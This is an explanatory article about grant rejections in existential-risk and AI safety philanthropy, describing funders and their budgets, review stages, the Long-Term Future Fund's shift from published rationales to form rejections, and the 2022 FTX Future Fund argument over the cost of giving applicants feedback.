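# Explaining grant rejections in existential-risk and AI safety funding

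## How grants are decided in existential-risk work and what a rejection can tell the applicant

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Philanthropy pays for much of the research, policy work and training aimed at reducing these risks, and a large and growing share of the money goes to work on risks from advanced AI. Grantmakers assess applications and recommend or decide grants, whether or not the money is their own.

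Funders often send unsuccessful applicants a form rejection, a standard message that gives no reason specific to the application. Individual feedback, with reasons or advice about the applicant's own proposal, is less common. Some funders also publish write-ups of their decisions, but these nearly always cover grants they made rather than grants they refused.

### The funders and their money

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Longview Philanthropy advises other rich donors, while foundations such as Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation make their own grants. Pooled funds combine gifts from many donors. They include the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, and one run by Astralis. The Survival and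 Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the newer Lightcone Commons use the S-process. Several evaluators, whom SFF calls "recommenders", each state how valuable they think more money would be to each project, and software combines their views into grants. Manifund, a platform where applications are public, works with regrantors, who each get a budget from a donor and decide for themselves how to grant it. Small early grants like these can matter. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023 got the research group Timaeus started. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million.

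Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), in its edition of 1 November, estimates AI safety giving as follows.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | General applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | no |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | no |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | no |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | no |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | no |
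| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | no |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | no |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11m | yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10m | yes |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | yes |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million for 2025, with a little double counting where one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% to 54%, but the three largest funders still account for nearly 80% of the total. Coefficient is also committing money faster. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $352 million in August alone, about as much as the same portfolio committed in all of 2025.

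Funding looks even more concentrated when counted by donor instead of by organisation. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million recommended in SFF's main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's founding donor, supplied the rest, and both men are backing Lightcone Commons.

Only six of the thirteen funders take general applications, and those six expect to give about $142 million, or 8% of the total. Coefficient runs calls for proposals, and one of its teams accepts applications that fit none of them, but it finds most of its grants through its own research. Macroscopic does not answer most of the proposals it receives. Much of the money is therefore granted without an application, and people whose projects are passed over by one of these funders get no rejection to learn from.

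New donors may change existential-risk funding. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that a year would provide roughly $40 billion annually for all causes. Nobody knows how much of it will reach existential-risk work. In July the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

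In AI safety funding, grantmakers are scarcer than money. Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) gives a quick, low-confidence estimate of 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigating and recommending AI safety grants. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser writes that he expects a new AI grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year. Explaining rejections takes time that these few people could spend evaluating grants.

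### From submission to decision

The first stage of an application is usually short. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research, Open Philanthropy asked for a 300-word expression of interest and promised an answer within two weeks. Some applicants got the reply "revise and resubmit". Those who passed sent a full proposal with a research plan, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, Open Philanthropy would probably decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal, after only a short video call.

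Rejections at the first screening tend to have little reasoning behind them. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, one grantmaker says he looks for whatever would lead him to a "no" the fastest. This spares weak applicants a long wait and leaves more time for strong proposals, but the grantmaker may have one objection and no opinion on the rest of the plan. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's 2026 call for founders, automatically filters out submissions that have nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-generated, so no person forms a reason for rejecting them. Hazell, who spent two and a half years at Coefficient, regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals rejected outright or left in the queue, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

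Funders differ in what they write down during the fuller assessment. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, an offshoot of the Long-Term Future Fund, assigns each application to a principal investigator, who writes up its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scores it from −5 to +5. Other fund managers can then read the write-up and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score passes a threshold, which its *Our grantmaking process* puts at "likely" between 2.5 and 3. This procedure produces a written assessment of every application, including those the fund rejects.

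At Coefficient, the main document comes later in the process. As Open Philanthropy described it, an investigator who wants a grant approved sends internal decision makers a write-up that makes the case for the project. Open Philanthropy's *Our Grantmaking So Far* mentions a template for these write-ups and a shorter approval route for a small share of each program officer's grants. A proposal that the investigator drops before this point may not have a comparable document, so someone explaining the rejection would have to write the reason from scratch.

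Grantmakers never make some of their reasons explicit. 80,000 Hours describes AI safety grantmaking as less quantitative than other impact-focused philanthropy, with grantmakers relying mostly on personal heuristics, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They also judge people, partly by what former co-workers say about them. The review's author has often heard the remark that an applicant would not come across well on Capitol Hill. A grantmaker can say that to a colleague but would probably hesitate to put it in an email to the applicant.

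The funder then compares the project with its funding bar, the expected value per dollar below which it declines projects. If a project has expected value V and costs C, it clears a bar b when V/C is at least b. The bar depends on the funder's budget and on what else the money could buy. The decision on a marginal grant, one just above or just below the bar, can therefore change when a donor gives more or stronger proposals arrive, even if the project stays the same.

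Averaging scores can also make a rejection harder to explain, because the fund may have several grantmakers' reasons rather than a single one to pass on. Scores of 4, 4 and −1 average 2.33, as do scores of 2, 2 and 3, so both applications miss a threshold of 2.5. But two grantmakers were keen on the first application and one objected, while nobody was especially keen on the second.

When a commenter asked why organisations that Coefficient rates highly still lack money, Muehlhauser listed several possible reasons, none of them a criticism of the work. The organisations may want a wider spread of funders. More money might do good, but not enough to meet Coefficient's bar for funding. Coefficient may have funded them recently and be unable to look into new needs every few months, or they may be waiting in a queue until staff are free.

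For a typical grant, Coefficient Giving now requires active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. After this conditional approval, grants staff check legal restrictions and send a formal recommendation to a funding partner, according to its process page. Few grants seem to fail at the legal stage; at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, almost all approved applications pass. Donors are a larger source of uncertainty because, as Hazell notes, they sometimes have firm preferences against work that a grantmaker would like to support. When a donor's preference is the reason for a rejection, the grantmaker may not be free to share it.

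### Who gets to hear the reason

The applicant, other funders and the public all have an interest in a funder's reasons, and a funder can share them with one of these audiences but not another.

*The Grant Decision Boundary*, published by the Long-Term Future Fund, listed fictionalised versions of grants that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected, so that donors could see what further money would fund. Because the fund had disguised the cases, applicants could not use the list to find out where their own projects stood. By contrast, according to *SoGive Grants*, SoGive's small pilot programme granted £223,000 to six projects and gave detailed feedback to every applicant it rejected.

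In a reply to *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders*, a Longview grantmaker agreed that there was little public evidence of Longview doing useful work. The grantmaker offered to share much more with people who were seriously considering giving over $100,000 to AI safety, or closely advising someone who was. The reviewer answered that most of the information was probably harmless to make public, and that people cannot sensibly send donors to an adviser whose recommendations they have never seen. In the same discussion, an SFF developer explained that recommenders can read one another's notes on each applicant.

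After a rejection, applicants need to know what to do next. Other funders need to know whether the project is still worth considering. They worry about adverse selection, the tendency of projects still seeking money to be worse than average because better-informed funders have already declined them. One commenter therefore suggested to Muehlhauser that Coefficient tell SFF which of his explanations applied to which organisation. The public, including small donors, wants to judge the funder, and can see a fair amount about grants made. The Manifund database presented in *Announcing Trace* covered over 4,500 grants at its launch in August 2026, but it does not list refusals. According to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, outsiders cannot even tell whether a project has all the money it needs or will fold without another $30,000.

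### What a rejection can contain

For the applicant, rejections run along a scale from very little to a great deal:

1. Outcome only. The funder says no.
2. Stage reached. The applicant also learns whether the proposal fell at the first screening, after a full assessment or at final approval.
3. Rank band. The funder says roughly where the proposal stood, for example in the bottom half or just under the bar.
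4. Category of reason. The funder picks from a short list of standard causes, such as scope or cost.
5. Written critique. Someone sets out what they found wrong with this particular proposal.
6. Conversation. The applicant can ask questions and correct mistakes.

A proposal that gets no reply does not reach even the lowest step.

Knowing the stage at which an application was rejected can tell the applicant a lot, as a 2026 round shows. The platform grantmaking.ai, which Manifund houses, received 581 applications for $1 million. Reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91, and 33 projects received funding. A rejection that gave only the outcome would not distinguish the 143 applications that were screened out from the roughly 350 that passed screening without an endorsement, or from the at least 58 that were endorsed but not funded. Applicants in the last group have good reason to keep looking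 for funding.

A longer rejection message is not always more useful to the applicant. Grantmakers' power gives their words extra weight, and 80,000 Hours warns that applicants may treat a passing thought as a condition for funding. Applicants over-update when they change their plans more than a short comment justifies, often because it came from a funder. A critique based on one quick objection can mislead them this way, whereas "rejected at first screening" would not. A critique also takes more work, because someone has to write it in a form fit for the applicant to read, while a fund that scores every proposal already has the stage and rank on file.

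### What to do after each kind of "no"

"Not good enough" means that the grantmaker expects the project to achieve too little, or thinks it might do harm. The applicant should change the plan substantially or drop it. Sending it unchanged to another funder makes sense only if there is some reason to think the grantmaker is wrong, as there sometimes is. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's managers recall that, while at the Long-Term Future Fund, they were the first to fund Robert Miles's explainer videos on AI safety, when other funders were sceptical. They now count that among their better grants. If the grantmaker is worried about harm, for instance that the work would speed up AI progress, the applicant needs to be told that specific worry, since cutting the budget would not address it.

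An applicant whose proposal was judged good but below the bar has good reason to persist. The same proposal may succeed with a funder with a lower bar or different views, or with the same funder once it has more money. A smaller version can also clear the bar if it keeps most of the value for much less money. Abandoning the project is probably the worst response, but an applicant who sees only a form rejection could easily choose it.

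"Wrong person for the project" is an objection to the applicant rather than the idea. *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) argues that ordinary applications wrongly bundle the two by requiring people to find a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and nominate themselves to run it. An applicant rejected for this reason can look for a co-lead, build a record on something smaller or pass the idea on. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, takes proposals from people who do not expect to lead the work and pays $10,000 for those it publishes. This reason is awkward to give because it concerns a person and may rest on private references, but without it an applicant may spend months rewriting a plan that was fine.

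"Outside our scope" is not a judgement of quality, so the applicant should send much the same proposal to a funder that covers the area. A funder's scope can also change. In September 2026, Coefficient handed its career development and transition programme to BlueDot Impact and began directing that programme's applicants there.

Lack of staff time fits none of the four, because nobody has reached a verdict on the project. An applicant rejected for this reason can sensibly try another funder or reapply when the first has more capacity. Hazell found these rejections especially hard to deliver, since the proposal might well have been good enough to fund. An applicant who mistakes one for "not good enough" may give up a project that nobody had properly assessed.

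## The Long-Term Future Fund: from published reasons to form rejections

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, mostly to individuals and young projects, from 2017 until August 2026. It was one of the pooled funds at EA Funds, which grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited time and money. Lowe Lundin, who heads its successor, reports in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) that the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 a grant. In 2019 the fund published its reasons for every grant it recommended and publicly discussed some of its rejections. By 2023 it gave most rejected applicants no specific reason.

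### The 2019 write-ups

The April 2019 round brought in almost 100 applications, and the fund recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. Four managers, Helen Toner, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu and Oliver Habryka, explained every grant in *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), a report on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The manager most in favor of a grant normally wrote its explanation. Wage's entry on a biosecurity summit was two sentences long, while Habryka's longest entry was well over a thousand words.

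Habryka thought that funders in the movement gave little feedback to the organisations they funded or turned down, usually because they were short of time. He therefore tried to explain what had actually persuaded him, even where another argument would have been easier to defend in public. He hoped this would help readers understand his future decisions.

His most contested entry was a $28,000 grant to Mikhail Yagudin for printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction that teaches scientific reasoning. The organisers of two international mathematics olympiads would give them as prizes to about 650 contestants, at up to $43 a set. Habryka asked what the book does for its readers, whether contestants are good people to reach, and whether the team could carry out the plan. He noted that many leading people in the community, including some grantees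 and grantmakers, had come in through reading the book. Contestants seemed promising because olympiads select for high intelligence and because people that age have not yet made many big decisions about their lives. He called the team "the weakest link in the argument". He did not know Yagudin and had received no strong endorsement of him, but two groups with experience of similar projects were involved, and the grant seemed unlikely to do much harm.

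One reader wrote that there was no evidence that the books were the most cost-effective way to interest contestants in the long-term future, that introductions to effective altruism were cheaper, and that a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing. Others thought that 2,000 pages of fan fiction in four volumes might put people off. Yagudin replied that $43 a set was an upper limit and that he now expected to pay $34 to $40 for the first olympiad. Habryka answered that recruiting schoolchildren into a movement was not the aim and would be wrong. He said the organisers had read this book and wanted to give it away, and he doubted they would give away the suggested alternatives. Another commenter wrote that the fund should either not make such a grant or make it in private.

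The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that paid out the fund's grants, still had to check each recommendation. The official record, EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), shows $875,150 going to 21 recipients, two fewer recipients and $48,000 less than the managers had recommended. The only pair of grants on the original list that adds up to $48,000 is the book grant plus one of the two $20,000 grants, so unless other amounts changed, the book grant was one of the two that did not go through.

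Habryka expressed more doubts about the largest grant than about the books. He recommended $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, but wrote that all its founding staff had left, that it was struggling to attract talent and that its remaining staff did not find the introductory workshops exciting. He supported it mainly for its past impact, and because it had skipped its usual fundraiser and might otherwise have to lay people off. He also disclosed that his own project, the website LessWrong, received operational support from the centre, which technically made him its employee. An entry like this teaches future applicants a lot about what worries a grantmaker, but the organisation has to accept public criticism along with the money.

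The report was also hard on its writer. One commenter found it more informative than a typical report from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its detailed research. But the commenter warned that having to defend every entry against uncharitable and sometimes rude comments would discourage anyone from producing another. A potential applicant disagreed, saying that grantmakers steer the movement and need all the criticism they can get. When a reader later asked whether this level of detail was sustainable, Habryka said he was happy with how the discussion had gone but didn't have time to write a proper retrospective.

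### Answering unsuccessful applicants in public

Habryka also gave his common reasons for not recommending a grant. Some applications had little to do with effective altruism and looked as if the applicant had sent them to many funders. He could not understand others. Still others carried risks the applicant had not thought through, set an ambitious goal with few resources, or came from people whose earlier work he did not think was good enough. A few asked for less than the fund's $10,000 minimum.

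Other plans seemed good but came from people he could not assess without a lot of work. He estimated that checking on a stranger took at least five extra hours and often ten. Doing this for 50 applications would take 250 to 500 hours, while the board had spent about 80 hours on the whole round. Referrals and earlier online discussions therefore mattered a lot, and a stranger with a sound plan could be rejected because nobody had time to find out more about them.

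A reader asked for a list of the runners-up. Habryka would not name unsuccessful applicants without their permission, but he had told all applicants that he would give feedback in the thread to anyone who asked there. He had also promised direct feedback to about seven people who he thought would particularly benefit from it.

One of the resulting exchanges corrected a mistake by the fund. The EA Hotel in Blackpool offered people free or cheap lodging while they worked on effective altruism projects. Habryka listed what he liked about it and his concerns, including that its founders had been too eager for press coverage. The founder replied that they had never sought any. A journalist from *The Times* had booked a phone call and then appeared at the door with a photographer, and the hotel had since turned down about 20 media requests. Habryka added a note that he now thought his point was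 mostly false. If the fund had sent a form rejection, the founder could not have corrected this before the next round, when Habryka expected to recommend a grant.

Jeffrey Ladish had asked for five months' funding to study whether a project could help civilisation recover from a collapse. Habryka sent Ladish the questions that could change his own mind, such as whether a catastrophe that killed less than 90% of the population could still lead to complete collapse. Ladish later reported that he had spent a couple of months on the subject. He concluded that most collapses would be temporary and that states were much better placed than individuals to help with rebuilding, so he moved on to other work. He might have reached the same conclusions without the feedback, but it gave him specific questions to investigate.

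The exchange with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute shows how one manager's comments can mislead an applicant about a group decision. Habryka wrote that he was unsure about the value of the institute's outreach to policymakers and did not think its research addressed the most fundamental questions. After the institute's Seth Baum wrote a long and careful defence, Habryka explained that his own recommendation had been positive, that he was one of five voting members, and that the other members' doubts would have been more important to address.

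Criticism of people was more awkward. Habryka told ALLFED, which works on feeding the world after a catastrophe, that he had had relatively bad experiences with parts of its team and had heard similar concerns from others. ALLFED thanked him for the feedback but asked to hear more in private.

Habryka could not keep up with the requests for explanations even from this one round. An applicant who had sought $12,375 to build a database of existential-risk projects asked why the fund had rejected the proposal. Habryka promised an answer within a few days, later apologised for the long delay, and then said he planned to reply around the time of the next grant announcements.

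### More applications and less feedback

The public write-ups continued for a while. EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) covers 13 grants worth $415,697. The length of each entry again depended partly on how much time the manager had. EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020) lists another 13, worth $488,350. According to Habryka's *Long-Term Future Fund* report on the November 2020 round, applications tripled from the previous round, while high-quality applications, as measured by the managers' average scores, only doubled. The fund supported ten projects, so rejections were growing faster than high-quality applications.

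In a public question-and-answer thread held by the fund, Asya Bergal, a manager who later chaired it, was asked for the most common reasons for rejection. She said that, leaving aside applications that were obviously a poor fit, she usually did not think the project would be valuable enough for the long-term future, even if the applicant did it well. Less often, she lacked evidence that the applicant would do it well. Her examples included research on a question that did not seem important, a poor method for answering a good question, a solution that did not address the real bottleneck, and writing that its intended audience would not receive well. Some applicants proposed projects that would need exceptional execution but had no track record and no referees she trusted. Others wanted to build the movement, but several people had reported bad experiences with them. Often, a project seemed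 good but not as good as others the fund wanted to support.

A rejected applicant could not tell from a general list which of these reasons applied. The thread was more useful to people who had not applied yet. A physicist asked whether the fund expected applicants to have a track record in AI safety research, and Bergal said it did not. She thought paying a smart person to test their fit for the field was a very good use of money, and she set a lower bar for that than for a research project by someone she already knew.

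Individual feedback was meanwhile becoming rarer. In another thread, a manager mentioned that the fund offered applicants one-off feedback. An applicant replied that the rejection email had said the fund did not, because of the number of applications. The manager agreed and explained that requests had overwhelmed the fund, so it now offered feedback only on some applications, when a manager was interested in giving it. If applicants received no offer, their proposal might have been weak, or the manager might just have been busy.

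The same applicant worried that a small group of funders who reject whatever does not fit their perspective would make the field more uniform, because people would learn to propose what the funders liked. The manager answered that the fund had deliberately chosen managers with different views and had made many grants that one or more of them would not have funded. Outsiders had been able to see some of those disagreements in 2019, but they could hardly check the manager's claim from form rejections.

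The fund's public reporting became patchier too. *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime* announced that the fund would take applications all year round, consider grants as small as $1,000 and make some grants anonymously, without reporting them publicly. These changes made the fund more useful to people who needed a small sum quickly or had good reason for privacy, but they also ended the fixed rounds that had given the managers a natural occasion to explain a batch of decisions. When Bergal stepped down as chair, she wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had "fairly little insight" into how the fund was operating.

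In 2023, while the fund was looking for her replacement, the manager Linch Zhang said that some months earlier he had written fairly elaborate feedback for an applicant, but someone had dissuaded him from sending it. He thought this was probably for the right reasons, though he did not say what they were. Since he had already written the feedback, the objection must have been to something other than the work of writing it, perhaps what the applicant would do with it or the correspondence that might follow.

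Zhang said he would love the fund to give more feedback if it had about three times as many grantmakers. Until then, he put other things first, including faster decisions, more people looking at each application, communication with the public, fundraising, and feedback for the most promising applicants and grantees. He also wrote that 97% of the time he would be happy to share the managers' thoughts with the applicant and the rest of the world, so secrecy does not seem to have been his main concern.

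### The numbers for 2023

A fund manager later posted the 2023 figures under *Grantmakers should give more feedback*, a complaint by the founder of effective altruism's national group in Romania. The Long-Term Future Fund received about 911 applications that year and made 196 grants, a success rate of about 22%. Its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the movement itself, received about 492 applications and made 121 grants, or 25%.

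The manager had pulled the numbers quickly from a database and warned against taking them too seriously. The totals include applications that people withdrew, perhaps often because another funder had paid for the project, and some that the funds referred elsewhere. They also include hopeless applications, such as one from a homeless shelter to the Long-Term Future Fund, and the manager thought that spam had increased. A serious applicant's chances were therefore better than 22%. A low success rate also doesn't prove that a funder has a high bar. The FTX Future Fund, a much larger funder that collapsed in 2022, accepted about 4% of applications that year, but the manager thought its bar was substantially lower than the Long-Term Future Fund's in 2023.

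Even rough figures were useful. One prospective applicant had guessed a success rate a tenth of the real one, and suggested publishing the numbers regularly. Getting those numbers from a database takes far less time than writing individual feedback. Spending fifteen minutes on feedback for each of the roughly 715 applications that did not lead to a grant would take almost 180 hours a year.

### Fictionalised near misses

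In August 2023 the fund tried another way of explaining itself. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* described fictional but representative projects the fund might support, depending on how much it raised over the next six months. The post was mainly for donors, who wanted to know what their money would add. A reader who featured it on the Forum had been sad to hear that EA Funds would stop publishing all its grants, and thought the post largely made up for this.

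A second list followed in November, with ten entries ranging from $7,000 to $130,000. All of them represented projects that the fund had narrowly rejected for lack of money. Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, based each entry on one to three real applications from roughly the previous three months.

One entry is a request for $50,000 to support a software engineer for six months while he moves into technical AI safety. He has seven years' experience at prominent technology companies, has changed career successfully before, helps run a local effective altruism group and has never asked for a grant. He plans to take courses, prepare for interviews and run experiments on the inner workings of Leela Go Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The grant would replace half his previous salary, which suggests that he earned about $200,000 a year.

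A real engineer with a similar background could learn that such a plan was nearly good enough in late 2023, at about that price, which is a good reason to try again when the fund has more money, or to ask for less. Suppose the project's value per dollar was 80% of the bar. Cutting the cost from $50,000 to $40,000 without losing value would raise value per dollar by a quarter, to exactly the bar, though the engineer in the example would then be living on 40% of his old salary. A commenter suggested offers of this kind, and someone from the fund replied that it made them fairly regularly, but that applicants often had other options that made a 20% cut unattractive.

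The entry does not explain why the project fell below the bar. It describes his strengths and his plan, but the managers may have doubted that the Go experiments would teach him much, or thought that he could afford to make the move without a grant. A better plan would help only if the experiments were the problem. An entry about building lie detectors for language models comes closer to giving a reason, because it mentions that the applicant's previous grant had gone fairly well but that its results were not among the top 5% from the previous year's grantees.

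The fund had changed the details and sometimes merged several applications, so even the engineer behind the entry could not be sure it described him. Someone else with a form rejection and a similar CV might have been far below the bar, since Parikh and Zhang had picked some of their most promising rejections. Parikh worried that the list might discourage good people from applying. When a reader suggested adding some successful projects to reassure them, the reply was that grants just above the bar looked much like the rejections listed, because quality did not drop sharply there.

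The 2024 list, *The Grant Decision Boundary*, mixed accepted and rejected projects. Its nine entries ranged from $6,000 for weekend research on making language models easier to interpret to $175,000 for three years of a PhD. One reader complained about not knowing which projects had been accepted. This hardly mattered to donors, since all nine showed roughly what more money would fund. But applicants learned less than they had from the November list, because they couldn't tell whether a project resembling their own had been accepted or rejected.

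The disguises also prevented anyone outside the fund from checking later whether it had been right about those applicants. The 2019 reports, by contrast, named the recipients, so a Forum post in June 2021 could review how the fund's 2018 and 2019 grantees had done.

### Complaints from applicants

The complaint that prompted the 2023 figures was based on its author's experience with the Infrastructure Fund. He had gone to the fund's office hours at a London conference in 2022 to get more detail about his own application, and found other people there with the same problem. He said the fund gave no feedback by default and a single sentence on request. He accepted that detailed feedback takes a lot of time, but did not think this could justify giving almost none. He argued that people in the movement, who were constantly told to apply when in doubt, would become resentful if they then heard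 nothing useful and did not know the odds. He was especially worried about founders of national groups, whose experience could affect a whole country's movement.

One person who had assessed grants replied that most unsuccessful proposals were closer to making no sense than to needing one more improvement, so honest feedback would often be harsh and upsetting. Another commenter advised applicants to ask people they knew, such as the leaders of their local group. But the complainant had founded a national group himself, and he did not know what the grantmakers wanted either. A third commenter agreed that rejection was driving people out of the movement, but expected compulsory feedback to worsen the shortage of grantmakers and preferred to stop telling everyone to apply.

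Zhang's general case against detailed feedback had prompted much of the complaint, but he was open to giving applicants some broad feedback if it took little work from the managers. He hoped to do this by extending a new dashboard for communicating with grantees, which EA Funds had been working on with Manifund. He thought they could have something reasonable within the year, but called this "a prediction not a commitment", and hiring, fundraising and faster evaluations came first. He also doubted that it would make applicants feel better treated, because people feel respected when someone spends time on their concerns, and they would know that nobody had done so if the message was automated.

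Another applicant had spent almost a year building a local community as a volunteer when EA Funds rejected their request for a small grant. The generic rejection email asked them to rate the experience, which would take "just a minute". The applicant wished the fund had spent a minute on feedback. Someone who worked there part-time was sorry to hear it and linked to notes on why grantmakers do not usually explain rejections. Another reader thought the applicant was well worth funding, but that the work was hard to understand for people who could not see it, so references might be crucial. That reader had not seen the fund's assessment and was guessing.

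A fund manager suggested that EA Funds attracted so many complaints partly because it discussed its decisions in public, which made it easier to criticize than other funders. That fits the events of 2019, when the most fully explained grants drew the fiercest arguments. It also means the number of complaints is a poor guide to which funder treats applicants worst.

### The successor's promises

Parikh announced the end of the fund in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). He and the other managers wanted to do other work, and he felt that a new team should not inherit the fund's name because its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. He promised waiting applicants an answer "either way", but not reasons. With permission, the fund had already passed almost all its applications to Lightcone Commons. The fund might also send promising applications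 to the new team, including some it had decided not to fund, and would tell those applicants when it did. An applicant who received both a rejection and a referral notice would know that the managers had seen promise in the project, which an ordinary form rejection would not reveal.

Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000 to early-stage projects, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page. Lundin has promised to keep the public database of grants and to publish quarterly reports with overall statistics and a representative selection of write-ups explaining what the fund supported and why. Grants that need privacy will appear only in the statistics. The first report is due before the end of 2026.

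This would bring back part of what the old fund published in 2019, but only for successful projects. In the launch post, Lundin offers applicants quick and reliable responses but doesn't mention individual feedback for those who are rejected. Lundin does point out that a funder who has seen many similar projects can tell grantees "what usually goes wrong", which most rejected applicants would also like to know.

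## The FTX Future Fund and the 2022 argument over the cost of feedback

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It aimed to give away at least $100 million that year, almost three times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave in its whole existence. One of its first experiments was an open call that gave anyone three weeks to apply. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports that the call drew more than 1,700 applications and that the fund supported 69 of them with about $26 million. The fund turned down more than 1,600, nearly all without individual reasons.

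In May 2022 the fund's staff defended this policy on the Effective Altruism Forum. Later that month Linch Zhang, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, argued more generally that detailed feedback is rarely worth a grantmaker's time.

### The open call

Each application's first reviewer scored it out of ten. About 43% got at least 4, meaning the reviewer saw some chance of funding it, and 20% got at least 6, meaning it deserved fairly close consideration. The fund supported 18% of those that scored 6 or more. By these figures, it turned down about 280 applications with a first score of at least 6 and nearly all of the roughly 970 that scored below 4. Applicants couldn't tell from the rejection whether they had scored a 7, which was good reason to try other funders, or a 2, which probably wasn't.

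Most applications had little to do with the fund's goals, and staff could reject them quickly. They spent much of their time debating borderline cases. The open call took about twice as long as they had hoped, and they thought their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour. They did not plan to hold another in the next few months.

Beckstead and colleagues did publish some general lessons on 1 July. One of their most common complaints was that applications were too vague about what the applicant would do. They found a first draft or a prototype much more interesting than an abstract description. They had also hoped for projects that could start small and grow very large, but instead got requests for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars up front. Future applicants could use this advice, but those already turned down had to guess whether it applied to them.

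One applicant had still heard nothing by then and asked under the update whether silence meant rejection. The confirmation email had come from an address that did not accept replies. A member of the team contacted the applicant to find out what had happened.

### The staff's defence and the replies

Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, wrote *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (2022) mainly to answer worries that it was spending too fast and too carelessly. He said that two people had reviewed every application to the open call, and that at least two further experts had looked at most of those it funded. A commenter called Tee, who worked with project leaders, raised the lack of feedback. Tee said that supporters of established organisations wanted to know what a rejection from the field's largest new funder implied about the project and the people running it,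 and that the leaders could not tell them.

Beckstead replied that the team had not seen how to give feedback well while also deciding quickly, running its regranting programme, handling other grants, hiring and reviewing its own progress. He said that feedback on 1,700 applications would be hard and would need "an innovative approach". Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, called it impossible. He thought the fund could either make no grants or accept that most applicants would hear little.

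Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, disagreed. If the fund could judge thousands of proposals on a wide range of subjects in two weeks, well enough to allocate $100 million or more, he did not see how it could be unable to say anything useful about them. He thought it would help even to learn whether anyone had spent more than a minute on an application. Beckstead answered that only part of the $100 million would go through the open call and that complicated grants took longer than two weeks. His answer corrects Huszár's figures, but a weaker version of the argument still holds. A reviewer can reliably reject a proposal without being able to improve it, but should at least be able to say how far it got in the review.

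Huszár and another commenter suggested hiring someone to turn the reviewers' notes into feedback. Beckstead objected that early hires shape an organisation's culture, so he wanted to make them slowly, and there were many other things he could hire for. He also said existing staff would need to supervise the feedback to make sure it was good. A commenter called Rob added that anyone able to write helpful feedback could assess more proposals instead.

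Beckstead also feared angry applicants, most of whom were strangers to the fund. A badly worded sentence could end up on Twitter or lead to a threat of legal action, and a small risk per letter adds up. If the chance were one in a thousand, for example, the chance of at least one incident in 1,631 letters would be 1 − 0.999^1631, or about 80%. Someone who had worked at TripleByte, which interviewed programmers for recruitment, replied that the company had given feedback to every candidate, however badly they did, and that the fear of lawsuits and public-relations disasters was "much overblown". But TripleByte's interviewers noted specific faults during the interview, which a grantmaker who rejects a proposal in two minutes has not done.

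The same commenter pointed out that rejected applicants who hear nothing make up their own explanation, which the funder can neither see nor correct. Feedback therefore only has to be more accurate than what the applicant would otherwise believe, and most of the theories the commenter had heard were very cynical.

Rob thought people were badly underestimating how much feedback would slow the fund down. He guessed that doing it properly might cut an applicant's chance of funding by 30% or 50%, because the fund would get through fewer grants, and said he would rather have a 20% chance without feedback than a 10% chance with it. A commenter called Khorton, who regularly gave feedback to more than 80 people, objected that hardly anyone was asking for long critiques or continuing correspondence. Several people had asked only for a few prewritten categories. Rob conceded that choosing the main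 reason from a list was "probably fine/good", but said he had seen people try written feedback and find it a nightmare. By the end of this exchange their positions were close, since Khorton was arguing for something much shorter than the written feedback Rob opposed.

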